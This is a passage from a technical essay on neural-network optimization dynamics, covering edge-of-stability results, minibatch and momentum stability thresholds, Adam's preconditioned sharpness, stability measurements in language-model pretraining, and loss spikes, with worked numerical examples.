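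Galli, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *Flatland*, looked for the largest steps that still converge. Before each update, their method tries a step and compares the resulting loss with a ceiling based on earlier losses. It doubles the step while the loss stays under the ceiling and halves it if the loss exceeds it. The ceiling is somewhat above the current loss, so the method accepts updates that temporarily increase the loss. They tested it with full batches of 5,000 images on several standard architectures.

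In some runs, the sharpness fell within 100 updates to exactly 2/K, where K is the number of classes, and stayed there. This is the lowest possible value with mean squared error, because the curvature along each of the K biases in the last layer is always 2/K.

At these flattest places, the networks did no better than random guessing, and in at least one layer more than 95% of the units output zero. The gradients in the hidden layers had almost vanished, so the networks could hardly learn any further. The places were *saddles* rather than minima, meaning that the gradient was close to zero but the loss curved downwards in some directions. When Galli and colleagues kept η below K, so that the threshold 2/η stayed above 2/K, the networks passed through slightly sharper regions, trained successfully, and often reached better test accuracy than another method designed to work at the edge of stability.

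### A rule about curvature

In these results, large steps leave sharp basins and stay in flat ones, with the boundary at a sharpness of 2/η. Gradient descent cannot settle at a minimum sharper than this, apart from rare exceptions such as a run that lands exactly on the minimum. If the minimum is flatter, a run that comes close to it stays there. With minibatches, a run is less certain to stay in a flat basin, since label noise can move it to a sharper region in the solvable model of Xu and colleagues. Their solution assumes fairly small learning rates, and they suggest that the effect might disappear at very large ones.

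The rule does not depend on the loss at each minimum. In the example with two parabolas, suppose the floor of the narrow valley drops from a loss of 45 to −100, making it by far the better minimum. Starting from x = 10.1 with η = 0.5, the weight still makes exactly the same jumps and ends at the worse minimum, x = 0, where the loss is 0. This happens because each update depends on the slope and not on the loss itself. Mohtashami and colleagues describe the destination in their theorem as the global minimum, but their proof uses only slopes and curvatures, so it would work equally well if the sharp minimum were deeper.

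Where a run goes after leaving a sharp minimum therefore depends on its last jump and the slopes beyond the minimum. A lower loss on the far side of a ridge does not make the jump more likely. If the better solution is sharper than 2/η, the learning rate η is too large for the run to settle there.

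## Minibatch training with momentum: bouncing across valleys

In practice, developers train networks on minibatches and usually add momentum. Minibatch noise makes the loss fluctuate even when every step is short, so a jagged loss curve no longer shows that the steps overshoot. *A Walk with SGD* (Xing, Arpit and colleagues, 2018) avoids this problem by measuring the loss at points along the straight line between the parameters before and after each update.

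### The loss between two updates

Xing and colleagues trained several image classifiers without momentum. For each update, they calculated the loss on the full training set at ten evenly spaced points on the straight line from the old weights to the new ones. The loss falls along the whole line if the step stops short of the valley floor, but falls and then rises if the step overshoots it.

Xing and colleagues' main example was an 11-layer VGG trained on CIFAR-10. With full batches, the loss between consecutive updates began to dip in the middle after about 15 updates. Soon afterwards, consecutive gradients pointed in almost opposite directions, as they would if the weights were bouncing between two walls. With minibatches of 100 images, the loss still dipped, but consecutive gradients were less directly opposed and the weights travelled further from their starting point (1.7 after 40 updates,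 versus 1.4 with full batches). The researchers conclude that for most of training, SGD bounces between the walls of a valley, well above the floor, while moving along it.

They measured this height as the average loss at the two ends of a step minus the lowest loss found between them:

| Learning rate | Epoch 1 | Epoch 10 | Epoch 25 | Epoch 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0625 | 0.0199 | 0.0104 | 0.0025 |
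| 0.05 | 0.0102 | 0.0050 | 0.0035 | 0.0011 |

Halving the learning rate lowered the height about sixfold in the first epoch and a little more than twofold in the last.

They also counted the steps that crossed a barrier, meaning that the loss somewhere along the step was higher than at both ends. The VGG crossed no barriers in the 450 updates of epoch 1 or of epoch 10. It crossed 13 in epoch 100, all low compared with the loss at the time. Xing and colleagues therefore reject the common belief that SGD escapes local minima by crossing barriers.

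The count is weaker evidence than it seems, because a step that starts high on a wall can pass over a lower ridge without being counted. For example, the jump from x = 2 to x = −1 in the W-shaped landscape would not be counted, because the loss starts at 2 and the ridge's height is only 0. A slow climb over a high ridge would also register only as a low barrier, since each step covers a small part of it. The shape of the loss between updates is better evidence. A jump into another valley should produce two dips, but Xing and colleagues describe the curves as roughly convex, with one minimum.

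With minibatches, the lowest point along each step rose and fell from one step to the next. Xing and colleagues take this as a sign of bumps on the valley floor, which SGD can pass above when the learning rate is large. But the lowest point on one straight line may not be on the floor, because it can still be partway up a wall in another direction. Xing and colleagues also expected runs at small learning rates to hit the bumps and have to cross them. This did not happen, probably because there were ways around them.

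### Steps too long for the sharpest direction

Jastrzębski, Kenton and colleagues (2018), in *On the Relation Between the Sharpest Directions of DNN Loss*, trained a small convolutional network and a 32-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 with η = 0.01 and minibatches of 128. At each update in the first six epochs, they calculated how the training loss would change if the weights moved only along the Hessian's top eigenvector, by some multiple of the distance SGD would move them in that direction.

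On average, taking a quarter or half of the actual step lowered the loss. Taking twice the step raised it by 2.1% in the convolutional network and 3% in the ResNet, and taking four times the step raised it by 11.1% and 13.1%. So the actual step was close to the length at which moving in this direction no longer leaves the loss below its starting value. On a parabola, a step of that length lands at the same height on the opposite wall.

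The sharpness also peaked earlier and lower with a larger learning rate or a smaller minibatch. The threshold 2/η explains the effect of the learning rate, but it does not depend on the minibatch size.

Jastrzębski, Szymczak and colleagues (2020), in *The Break-Even Point on Optimization Trajectories of Deep Neural Networks*, explain the effect of minibatch size with a simple model. Along the top eigenvector, every training example has its own parabola, and all the parabolas have the same minimum but different curvatures. Let a be the average curvature, s² its variance across examples, and B the minibatch size, which is much smaller than the training set. Their stability condition can then be written as

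a + s²/(Ba) ≤ 2/η

If the condition fails, the average squared distance from the minimum grows. The second term comes from minibatches that happen to be steeper than average. Suppose η = 0.01 and s is four times a. Full-batch training is stable up to a sharpness of 200, but minibatches of 128 lower the limit to 178, and minibatches of 16 lower it to 100. Training reaches the *break-even point* when rising sharpness first hits the limit. Jastrzębski and colleagues conjecture that the sharpness never gets much higher afterwards, so that the learning rate and minibatch size used early in training limit the sharpness for the rest of the run.

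### Batch sharpness

The model covers one direction, whereas an actual update moves along the gradient of its own minibatch, on that minibatch's own loss surface. Andreyev and Beneventano (2024), in *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, therefore measure curvature there. If g is the gradient of a minibatch's loss, H is its Hessian, and E is the average over minibatches, then

batch sharpness = E[gᵀHg] / E[‖g‖²]

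A model with one weight and two training examples shows how batch sharpness can differ from full-batch sharpness. The examples' losses are parabolas with the same minimum and curvatures of 20 and 300, so the full-batch sharpness is the average, 160. With η = 0.01, the threshold 2/η is 200, so full-batch gradient descent converges, multiplying the error by −0.6 at each update. Minibatches of one example multiply it by either 0.8 or −2, and in the long run the error grows by about 26% per update. The batch sharpness is about 299 because it gives much more weight to the steeper example, which has a much larger gradient.

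Andreyev and Beneventano trained a fully connected network, a convolutional network and a ResNet on subsets of CIFAR-10. Batch sharpness rose during training and then hovered near 2/η, whatever the minibatch size. Full-batch sharpness settled at a lower value, and it was lower for smaller minibatches. This may be because, as in the two-example model, the full-batch Hessian averages away the differences between minibatches, but those differences affect every update.

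With a fixed learning rate, minibatch noise keeps the weights oscillating around a minimum even in a very flat valley, so oscillation would not by itself show that curvature limits these runs. To tell the two kinds of oscillation apart, Andreyev and Beneventano changed the settings in the middle of training. A larger learning rate only widens an oscillation caused by noise, but it sets off a catapult if the run is at the limit of stability. They saw catapults only when batch sharpness had already reached 2/η.

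Switching to smaller minibatches also triggered catapults. This is good evidence that full-batch sharpness is not the limiting quantity, because the switch itself does not change the full training loss or its sharpness. Adding artificial noise to full-batch gradients reproduced the lower plateau only when the noise came from reweighting the training examples, which also varies the curvature.

The threshold is less exact than 2/η is for full-batch training. Andreyev and Beneventano state a theorem that minibatch gradients grow exponentially on a quadratic approximation when batch sharpness exceeds 2/η by more than a small margin. But if the two curvatures in the example above are 100 and 230, the batch sharpness is about 209, and the run still converges, because an update on the first example lands exactly on the minimum. Measurements also vary. *SGD at the Edge of Stability* reports a run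 with η = 0.01 and minibatches of 100 in which batch sharpness was about 183, lower than the full-batch sharpness of about 200. Full-batch gradient descent gave a only slightly higher full-batch sharpness of 208. There is no formula yet for where full-batch sharpness settles, which depends on the earlier course of the run.

### What momentum does to the threshold

Momentum keeps a running sum v of past gradients, in which older gradients count for less:

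v ← βv + ∇L(w)

w ← w − ηv

This is *Polyak* or heavy-ball momentum, usually compared to a ball rolling down a slope. Each update equals β times the previous update plus a push from the current gradient, so the ball has inertia, and a β below 1 acts as friction. With β = 0.9, a common choice, a gradient from ten updates ago still has 35% of its original weight.

The effect depends on whether successive gradients agree. If they are all equal, they add up to 1/(1 − β) times a single gradient, so with β = 0.9 the weights move ten times as far per update. If the gradient flips sign at every update, as it does in a steady bounce, the terms mostly cancel and leave 1/(1 + β) of a single gradient, or about 53%. The learning rate at which the bounce starts to grow is therefore higher by a factor of 1 + β, and the stability threshold for full batches is

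(2 + 2β)/η

*Nesterov* momentum is a variant that computes the gradient at the point where inertia alone would carry the weights. Its threshold is

(2 + 2β)/(η(1 + 2β))

Cohen and colleagues derived both thresholds for quadratic losses and trained networks with full batches at several values of β. In each case the sharpness rose to the threshold for that method and levelled off.

Andreyev and Beneventano, with three co-authors, then tested momentum with minibatches in *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability*. With large minibatches, batch sharpness settled near the full-batch threshold. With small ones, it settled near

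2(1 − β)/η

for both kinds of momentum. For η = 0.01 and β = 0.9, the values are:

| Method | Small minibatches | Large minibatches |
|---|---|---|
| No momentum | 200 | 200 |
| Polyak momentum | 20 | 380 |
| Nesterov momentum | 20 | 136 |

So Polyak momentum nearly doubles the permitted curvature with large minibatches and cuts it to a tenth with small ones. The paper explains the reversal with a one-weight model like the one behind the break-even point. If a is the average curvature and σ² is its variance across minibatches, training reaches the limit of stability when

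a/(1 + β) + σ²/(a(1 − β)) = 2/η

Without momentum, this is the break-even condition, with σ² in place of s²/B. The first term describes the regular bounce, which momentum damps because opposite gradients cancel. The second term describes random kicks, which do not reliably cancel and which momentum prolongs over many updates.

At η = 0.01, as before, adding momentum with β = 0.9 raises the highest stable a from 198 to 319 if σ is a tenth of a, but lowers it from 100 to 19 if σ equals a.

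In the experiments, "small" meant at most 16 images per minibatch when training on 8,000 images. Much of practical CIFAR-10 training takes place in the wide transition between the two extremes. Raising β from 0.9 to 0.95 during a run with minibatches of 16 set off a catapult, as expected if the run was at the lower threshold. The evidence comes from small image classifiers, up to an 18-layer ResNet, and nobody has yet proved directly that batch sharpness governs stability under momentum.

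The comparison with training without momentum also depends on what stays fixed. At the same η, momentum with β = 0.9 moves the weights about ten times as far along a steady slope as plain SGD does. Plain SGD would need a learning rate of 0.1 to move them as far, and its threshold would then be 20 as well. So with small minibatches, momentum leads to flatter regions largely because it acts as a larger learning rate.

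### Can inertia carry training over a barrier?

Momentum can carry gradient descent over a bump in the loss that would otherwise stop it. Suppose the loss falls along a line with a slope of 1, rises with a slope of 1 to the top of a bump, and then falls again. Without momentum and with η = 0.01, gradient descent moves 0.01 per update and gets stuck in the dip before the bump.

With β = 0.9, the steps on the long slope grow to 0.1. If the weight arrives exactly at the bottom of the dip, its next steps are 0.080, 0.062, 0.046, 0.031, 0.018 and 0.006, and then it rolls back. It can therefore travel about 0.24 uphill, or up to 0.34 if its last downhill step carries it past the bottom. It clears a bump that rises over a distance of 0.2 but rolls back from one that rises over 0.4.

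Every step here is shorter than the bump, and each gradient is computed at the weight's current position. Momentum can thus carry a training run from one basin into another using short steps and local information. The run departs from local search only in that the loss does not fall at every step. Plain gradient descent with η = 0.1 moves equally fast on the slope but turns back at the dip, because its steps do not depend on its earlier direction.

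The distance that the weight can climb is proportional to the learning rate. With η = 0.001 and the same β, it is about 0.024, so the weight can cross only tiny bumps. This agrees with a more general result of Wang, Malladi and colleagues (2023), in *The Marginal Value of Momentum for Small Learning Rate SGD*. They prove that SGD with momentum behaves like plain SGD with learning rate η/(1 − β) when that rate is small. Over roughly (1 − β)/η updates, the two methods produce nearly the same distribution of outcomes, and the difference vanishes as the rate shrinks. They also prove that, over much longer runs, both methods drift in the same way along a connected set of minima.

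Momentum averages out noise in each update, which makes the path smoother, but after many updates the weights are about as scattered as they would be without it. With β = 0.9, the random part of a single update has only a nineteenth of the variance that it has under plain SGD at the matching learning rate. But successive updates share most of their past gradients, so their random parts tend to point the same way and add up.

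Wang and colleagues also compared the two methods at practical learning rates. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a pretrained language model, on five text-classification tasks:

| Task | Accuracy without momentum (%) | Accuracy with momentum (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 94.0 | 94.0 |
| SST-5 | 55.2 | 55.0 |
| SNLI | 87.7 | 88.4 |
| TREC | 97.2 | 97.2 |
| MNLI | 84.0 | 83.7 |

The differences are small and go in both directions. For a 50-layer ResNet trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, momentum made little difference with minibatches of 1,024 images but helped significantly with much larger ones, for which the best learning rate is higher.

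To find out why momentum helps there, they trained a ResNet on CIFAR-10 and replaced each update with several smaller ones, adding noise so that the total effect of the noise stayed the same. (The repeated minibatches of Mohtashami and colleagues served a similar purpose.) This weakens the effect of curvature but not the noise. As the updates became smaller, the advantage of momentum disappeared. Momentum had therefore helped mainly by damping the bounce across steep valleys, which allows a larger learning rate.

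These results make it unlikely that inertia takes fine-tuning at small learning rates to places that plain SGD could not reach. They are weaker evidence about large rates. *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability* reports that runs with and without momentum, matched on η/(1 − β), reached similar sharpness but ended up with different weights. Those weights could still lie in the same basin, and the barrier counts of Xing and colleagues do not help settle this because they come from training without momentum.

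Minibatch noise may also move training from one valley to another. *Noise-Driven Exploration and Transient Freezing Select Flat Minima in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026) proposes that SGD can hop between neighbouring valleys, mostly early in training while the ridges between them are low, and that the ridges then grow until the run is stuck in one valley.

### Does the bouncing contribute to learning?

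A minibatch gradient typically points mostly across the valley. *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace* (2018) found that the gradient soon lies almost entirely within the few sharpest directions, about as many as there are classes in the data. The paper suggested that learning might happen mostly in those directions, which would make the bouncing the main part of training.

Song, Ahn and Yun tested this in *Does SGD Really Happen in Tiny Subspaces?* (2025). They trained small networks on images and text until at least 95% of the gradient's length lay in the sharpest directions, then continued training in two ways. One kept only the part of each update in the sharpest directions, recalculated at every step, and the other kept only the rest.

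The loss stopped falling when only the sharp part of each update was kept, but with only the rest, it fell as fast as under ordinary SGD, even though most of each update was gone. The convolutional network had reached only about 53% training accuracy at the switch, so this was not because training was nearly finished. The results were similar for full-batch gradient descent at the edge of stability.

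A valley with curvature 1,000 across and 1 along its floor shows how this can happen. Suppose the weights are 0.01 to the side of the floor and 1 from the minimum along it. The slope is 10 across the valley and 1 along it, so the gradient points almost entirely across. But moving down the wall can lower the loss by only 0.05, while following the floor to the minimum lowers it by 0.5. With minibatches, noise keeps pushing the weights back up the wall. When Song and colleagues switched from minibatches to full batches at a small learning rate, the gradient quickly turned to point along the floor.

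*Suspicious Alignment of SGD* (2026) attributes the sharp part's failure to the step size, because at typical learning rates, moving in the sharp directions leaves the loss unchanged or raises it. Jastrzębski and colleagues had seen a simpler version of this in 2018. When they removed only the component along the top eigenvector from each update, the loss fell about as well as before.

Momentum further increases movement along the valley floor relative to movement in the sharp directions. Song and colleagues trained a small Transformer with full batches, η = 0.01 and β = 0.9, and measured how far each update moved the weights relative to the current gradient. On average, the updates were equivalent to a learning rate of 0.083 along the floor and 0.007 in the sharp directions, though the latter fluctuated widely. Summing the momentum terms gives a predicted value of 0.1 for a constant gradient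 and 0.005 for one that alternates in sign.

The bouncing still affects where training goes. In the 2018 experiment, the run without the top eigenvector reached a sharper region than ordinary SGD, while a run that moved only along the top eigenvector reached a flatter one but raised the loss. *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions* (2025) removed the sharp part of each update from the start of training. Test accuracy often matched or beat SGD's, but at larger learning rates many runs diverged early. Self-stabilization is a plausible explanation for the divergence, because without swings across the valley nothing pushes the weights towards lower sharpness.

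The long, overshooting part of each update therefore does little to lower the loss directly. Most of the improvement comes from a much smaller movement along the valley floor, as in the "river valley" picture of language-model training. That smaller movement is close to the gradual search that the argument about schemers assumes, but the overshooting helps determine which part of the valley it passes through.

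## Language-model pretraining with AdamW

Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training a language model. The model learns to predict each next *token*, a word or piece of a word, in a huge collection of text. Most developers have used AdamW for this stage. AdamW is a version of the Adam optimizer with weight decay. Adam gives every weight its own step size, so the threshold 2/η does not apply directly.

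### A separate step size for every weight

Adam keeps two running averages for each weight. If g is the latest minibatch gradient for that weight, the update is

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

ν ← β₂ν + (1 − β₂)g²

w ← w − ηm/√ν

The first average, m, is a form of momentum. The second, ν, tracks the typical squared size of the gradient. (In practice, Adam adds a tiny constant to √ν to avoid dividing by zero.) AdamW also shrinks every weight slightly at each update.

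Dividing by √ν removes the scale of the gradient. A weight with a steady gradient of 100 and a weight with a steady gradient of 0.01 both move by η per update. If the gradient flips sign at every update and β₁ is 0.9, m is only a nineteenth of the gradient's size, and the weight moves by η/19.

The division also changes which curvature matters for stability. Suppose the loss is a parabola of curvature a in one weight x, and ν stays fixed. Adam is then ordinary gradient descent with momentum on the rescaled weight y = ν^(1/4)x, for which the parabola has curvature a/√ν. With many weights, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian in the rescaled weights is called the *preconditioned sharpness*.

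At the stability threshold, the weight bounces for ever between x and −x, so each update has length 2x. The gradients alternate between ax and −ax, and averaging them leaves (1 − β₁)/(1 + β₁) of their size. The length of an update is therefore η(1 − β₁)ax/((1 + β₁)√ν). Setting this equal to 2x gives

a/√ν = (2 + 2β₁)/((1 − β₁)η)

For the usual β₁ of 0.9, the threshold is 38/η, which is 19 times as high as without momentum. Polyak momentum has a threshold of (2 + 2β)/η. With the same momentum coefficient, Adam's threshold is higher by a factor of 1/(1 − β₁) because Adam multiplies each new gradient by 1 − β₁.

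### Sharpness can keep rising under Adam

In real training ν changes along with the gradients, so it was not obvious that this threshold would matter. Cohen, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Gradient Methods at the Edge of Stability*, first trained a fully connected network on CIFAR-10 with ν frozen at values from an earlier run. The preconditioned sharpness rose to 38/η and levelled off, and the ordinary sharpness mostly stopped rising too. They then used full-batch Adam with a changing ν, and the preconditioned sharpness again settled at the threshold. This held for a range of η, β₁ and β₂, for several convolutional networks, and for other adaptive methods, including AdamW. (At extremely small learning rates it sometimes levelled off lower.)

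The ordinary sharpness, however, kept rising. At a small learning rate, the swings that began at the threshold produced large gradients, which raised ν and shortened the steps. This brought the preconditioned sharpness back below the threshold, and the swings died down without the weights having to move to a flatter region. For example, with η = 0.001 the threshold is 38,000, and a weight with a curvature of 380 and a √ν of 0.01 is exactly at it. If the curvature doubles, the weight swings until √ν doubles too, which returns it to the threshold in a region twice as sharp.

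At a larger learning rate, Cohen, Ghorbani and colleagues saw the sharpness itself drop after each crossing, as in a catapult. Adam thus has two ways to regain stability. Smaller values of η or β₂ led to sharper solutions. Among runs that took equally long to train, Adam ended in much sharper regions than gradient descent with momentum.

This means that for Adam, η limits the sharpness of the regions where training can settle only relative to the size of recent gradients, so the limit changes as those gradients change.

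The swings still affect where Adam goes. Cohen, Damian and colleagues apply the central-flow method to RMSProp, which is Adam without momentum, and find that adaptive optimizers move towards regions of lower curvature, where they can take larger steps. Sharpness can still rise if the swings offset only part of the progressive sharpening and the rescaling compensates for the rest. *A Rod Flow Model for Adam at the Edge of Stability* (2026) suggests that this combination, together with the higher threshold from momentum, may be why Adam is so forgiving in practice.

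Those results are for full batches. With minibatches, Cohen, Ghorbani and colleagues found that smaller batches kept the preconditioned sharpness lower, much as they do the ordinary sharpness under SGD. They also trained Transformers to translate English into German, raising the learning rate gradually over the first 40,000 updates. This *warmup* lowers the threshold as the learning rate rises. With large minibatches, the preconditioned sharpness rose until it met the falling threshold, then fell with it.

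### Is language-model pretraining at the edge?

With minibatches, the limit of stability depends on how much the curvature varies between batches as well as on the preconditioned sharpness, so comparing the sharpness with 38/η is not enough to tell whether training is at the edge of stability. Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, therefore find the limit by simulation. Their test extends one from the 2021 CIFAR-10 study, in which training continued on a quadratic approximation of the loss.

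They start from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights and the optimizer's running averages. They replace the loss of each minibatch with its quadratic approximation at the checkpoint, freeze ν, and run AdamW on these approximations for 25 or 50 updates. They repeat this with the same minibatches at various multiples of the actual learning rate, typically from 0.6 to 1.4, to find the critical multiple above which the simulated weights diverge. If it is between 0.9 and 1.1, they count the checkpoint as being at the edge of stability. A higher value means that the actual learning rate was below the edge, and a lower one means that the quadratic approximation diverges at the actual learning rate even though the real run did not.

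If the loss curves downwards in some direction, the simulation diverges at every learning rate, because each step downhill reaches a steeper part of the slope. A smaller rate only delays this. Cai and colleagues prevent it by adding a bowl-shaped penalty just strong enough to offset the most negative curvature.

At one checkpoint, the sharpest direction was nearly the same for ten minibatches, but their directions of strongest downward curvature were nearly at right angles to one another. Most of the downward curvature measured on a single minibatch is therefore specific to that minibatch. Cai and colleagues used a procedure that draws a new minibatch at every step, so that only the downward curvature that minibatches share builds up.

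They applied both measurements to over 3,000 checkpoints from more than 100 runs. The models resembled GPT, with 43 million to 787 million parameters, and most runs used FineWeb, a collection of web text.

They report slight negative curvature throughout pretraining. After warmup, its magnitude was usually at most a tenth of the greatest positive curvature. This was true of 79 of the 90 checkpoints from the three larger models at the three lowest peak learning rates. The loss around the weights is therefore shaped almost like a bowl. But a point where the loss curves downwards in any direction cannot be a local minimum, so these models had not reached one.

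Training was often, but not always, at the edge of stability. The table covers ten checkpoints per run, all taken while the learning rate was held at its peak.

| Parameters | Peak rates near the edge | Critical multiple 0.9 to 1.2 | Peak rates past the edge | Critical multiple below 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 104 million | 0.01 and below | 51 of 60 checkpoints | 0.02 and above | 19 of 20 |
| 344 million | 0.005 and below | 43 of 50 | 0.01 and above | 26 of 30 |
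| 787 million | 0.00125 and below | 29 of 30 | 0.0025 and above | 44 of 50 |

By the stricter criterion of 0.9 to 1.1, about three in five of the checkpoints at the lower rates were at the edge.

At rates far above the best one, the final loss was worse. With a peak rate of 0.04, the critical rate was on average about a tenth of the rate in use. But a rate past the edge isn't necessarily too high. The best peak rate for the largest model was 0.0025, and the totals in the table imply that at least four of the ten checkpoints at that rate were past the edge. Training can evidently work with somewhat larger steps than the quadratic approximation allows.

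Training can also leave the edge when the learning rate falls. In several runs with the smallest model, Cai and colleagues cut the rate abruptly. Nearly all checkpoints before the cut were at the edge, but none were after a cut from 0.002 to 60% of that value or less. After a cut to 70%, 26 of 36 later checkpoints were back at the edge if the peak rate had been 0.008, 7 if it had been 0.004, and none if it had been 0.0005. In the CIFAR-10 experiment with a lower learning rate, by contrast, the sharpness soon climbed to the new threshold. In some language-model runs, progressive sharpening may be too slow to reach the new threshold before training ends.

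Training also leaves the edge when minibatches are small. With 256 sequences per minibatch, the smallest model was at the edge only early on, and from update 3,600 the simulation stayed bounded at every multiple tested. With 512 or 1,024 sequences, the model remained near the edge for most of training. By contrast, Andreyev and Beneventano found small image classifiers at the edge for every minibatch size, though they used a different measure of stability and a different optimizer. Adam may partly explain the difference, since the noisier gradients from small minibatches raise ν and shorten its steps.

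The threshold size varied between datasets and correlated strongly with the largest minibatch that kept the final loss within 0.3% of the best, though there were only five datasets. Developers have a reason to use minibatches about that large, because bigger ones let more chips work in parallel. Large-scale training may therefore often be close to the point where the edge appears.

The simulation is a limited test of Adam because it freezes ν, which leaves out the adaptation that lets Adam enter sharper regions. Cai and colleagues also used a small vocabulary of 8,192 tokens and removed rare tokens from the test data, because a rare token has a very small ν and can dominate the measured curvature. Their results therefore describe the stability of the rest of the model better than what happens when a rare token appears.

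### Measurements on a model with 7 billion parameters

Standard methods for finding the sharpness can require hundreds of calculations with second derivatives, which takes a lot of compute for a large model. In *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics*, Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026) instead look for the smallest learning rate at which the next update would raise the loss. They keep the direction of the update fixed, double or halve a trial rate until they have bracketed the answer, and then narrow the range. This usually takes five or six evaluations of the loss. They call two divided by this learning rate the *critical sharpness*.

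On a quadratic loss without momentum, critical sharpness is an average of the preconditioned curvatures, weighted by how strongly the gradient points in each direction. It can therefore be well below the preconditioned sharpness if the update points mostly in directions of low curvature.

Kalra and colleagues first measured both quantities in a Transformer with about 100 million parameters, trained with AdamW on about a million tokens per update. The preconditioned sharpness fell during warmup, stayed at the threshold while the learning rate was constant, and rose when the rate decayed. Critical sharpness followed a similar pattern at lower values. They also show that weight decay hardly changes the threshold. For example, with η = 0.001, a decay strength of 0.1 lowers the threshold from 38,000 to 37,998.

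They then measured the critical sharpness of OLMo-2 7B, an open model, using checkpoints its developers published from its training on 4 trillion tokens. The sharpness dropped quickly at first, then rose for the rest of pretraining and through a later stage of training on 50 billion tokens of more selective data.

This is good evidence that progressive sharpening happens at 7 billion parameters, but it does not show that the model was at the edge. Kalra and colleagues had to use minibatches about 60 times smaller than the original and rebuild Adam's running averages, so they could not compare the values they measured with the actual threshold. The learning rate was also falling for almost the whole run, which raised the threshold, so the sharpening could have happened either at the edge or after the model had dropped below it.

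Another of their experiments shows that whether a step is too long depends on which loss is measured, since an update that improves one objective can sharply worsen another. They continued training OLMo-2 7B on mixtures of mathematics and its original data, and measured how large a step could be before it raised the loss on other data. With little original data in the mixture, the loss on the original data was about ten times as sensitive as the other losses. Accuracy on mathematics problems usually improved most at high learning rates with little original data, when the model left the region where its loss on the original data was low. Scores on a test of general knowledge were better when the model stayed in that region. The best compromise was a mixture with about 60% original data.

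### Along the river, then down to it

The learning rate usually varies over a pretraining run. In the *warmup-stable-decay* schedule, it rises during a short warmup, stays constant for most of training, and falls quickly at the end. Developers can extend the constant phase for as long as they have data and computing power. The older cosine schedule lowers the rate gradually and requires them to fix the length of the run in advance.

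With this schedule, the loss stays above that of a cosine run during the constant phase, then drops sharply as the rate decays, often ending below the cosine run. Wen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates*, explain this by supposing that the loss landscape is a steep valley with a river sloping gently along its floor. The measured loss is the height of the river plus the height of the weights above it. A high rate moves the weights downstream quickly but also keeps them bouncing high on the valley walls.

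The two-weight loss 50x² − y shows the trade-off. The curvature across the valley, in the x direction, is 100, and the loss along the river, where x = 0, falls by 1 for each unit increase in y. Minibatch noise adds a random amount with variance 1,000 to the gradient in x, and all runs start at x = y = 0, where the loss is 0.

| Run | Distance downstream | Average height above the river | Average loss |
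|---|---|---|---|
| η = 0.01, 200 updates | 2.0 | 5.0 | 3.0 |
| η = 0.001, 200 updates | 0.2 | 0.26 | 0.06 |
| η = 0.01, 1,000 updates | 10.0 | 5.0 | −5.0 |
| η = 0.001, 1,000 updates | 1.0 | 0.26 | −0.74 |
| η = 0.01 for 1,000 updates, then 0.001 for 50 | 10.05 | 0.26 | −9.8 |

After 200 updates the high learning rate looks like a poor choice, but after 1,000 it is ahead. Lowering the rate then reduces the loss by almost 5 within 50 updates, although the weights move only 0.05 further downstream. Nearly all of this drop comes from the weights settling onto the river. They made their downstream progress earlier, when bouncing raised the loss and partly hid that progress.

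Wen and colleagues prove similar results for landscapes with such a river. Gradient flow, gradient descent and SGD all follow the same river, and with SGD the extra height is roughly proportional to the learning rate. In this theory, a larger rate changes the speed but not the route, so training is more local than in the central-flow account, where the learning rate also affects the direction. This difference is partly a consequence of their assumptions. They assume that there is a single river that turns slowly, and for SGD, that the river is straight and the noise acts only across it. They also assume that the learning rate is small enough for the bouncing to come from noise rather than instability.

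They also looked for the valley in a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model. They trained it at a constant rate and measured the loss along the straight line between the checkpoints at 20 billion and 25 billion tokens. The loss dipped to a single minimum between them, as expected if the checkpoints lay on opposite walls of the valley. When the rate decayed over those 5 billion tokens instead, the loss fell smoothly along the whole line. There was no barrier between the checkpoints in either case. This test is more informative than that of Xing and colleagues, which covered one update at a time, but it concerns only one small model late in training.

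The valley may arise because some text is more predictable than other text. Wen and colleagues illustrate this with a toy language in which the model must predict a resident's name from a city, and each city has its own distribution of names. At the optimum, the total curvature of the loss for a city is 1 minus the sum of the squared probabilities of its names. This is about 0.02 if 99% of the residents share one name and the rest share another, and 0.9 if ten names are equally common. The loss is therefore gentle in the directions that affect predictable facts and steep in those that affect uncertain continuations, which form the valley's walls. In their experiments, the model learned the predictable tokens while the learning rate was constant and improved mostly on the uncertain ones during the decay.

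The results of Cai and colleagues suggest that large minibatches and a high learning rate often put training at the edge of stability during the constant phase, so instability, as well as noise, probably contributes to the bouncing. Decaying the rate can take training out of that regime, and the end of the run is then the part that most resembles a search by short steps.

### Loss spikes in large runs

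Large pretraining runs often have loss spikes, and Adam itself is one cause. *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (2025) tracks seven spikes in a Transformer with about 10 million parameters and β₂ = 0.999. Before each spike, ν shrank in parts of the network by a factor of almost exactly 0.999 per update because new gradients were adding almost nothing to it. At that pace, ν halves in about 700 updates, which raises the preconditioned curvature by 41% even if the loss landscape doesn't change.

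The loss spiked after the preconditioned curvature along the gradient had stayed above its threshold for some time. The large gradients then raised ν, and the loss came back down. The same sign of instability appeared at the onset of spikes in a model with 187 million parameters. Lowering β₂ made spikes rarer, as expected if they occur because ν reacts too slowly.

Some spikes have other causes. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026) distinguishes the immediate trigger of a spike from the underlying instability that makes a model vulnerable. In one case it cites, rounding to 16-bit numbers distorted the gradients in the attention layers, which combine information from different tokens, and training became unstable only later. A common remedy is to penalize large values of the log-partition function, the term that turns the model's raw scores into probabilities.

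A lower learning rate can also prevent spikes, but it can slow training and lead to a higher final loss, as *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) reports for a much lower rate in a model trained on chemical data. Some of that model's spikes never reversed without intervention. Changes to the architecture, including where the network normalizes its internal signals, did more to stabilize it.

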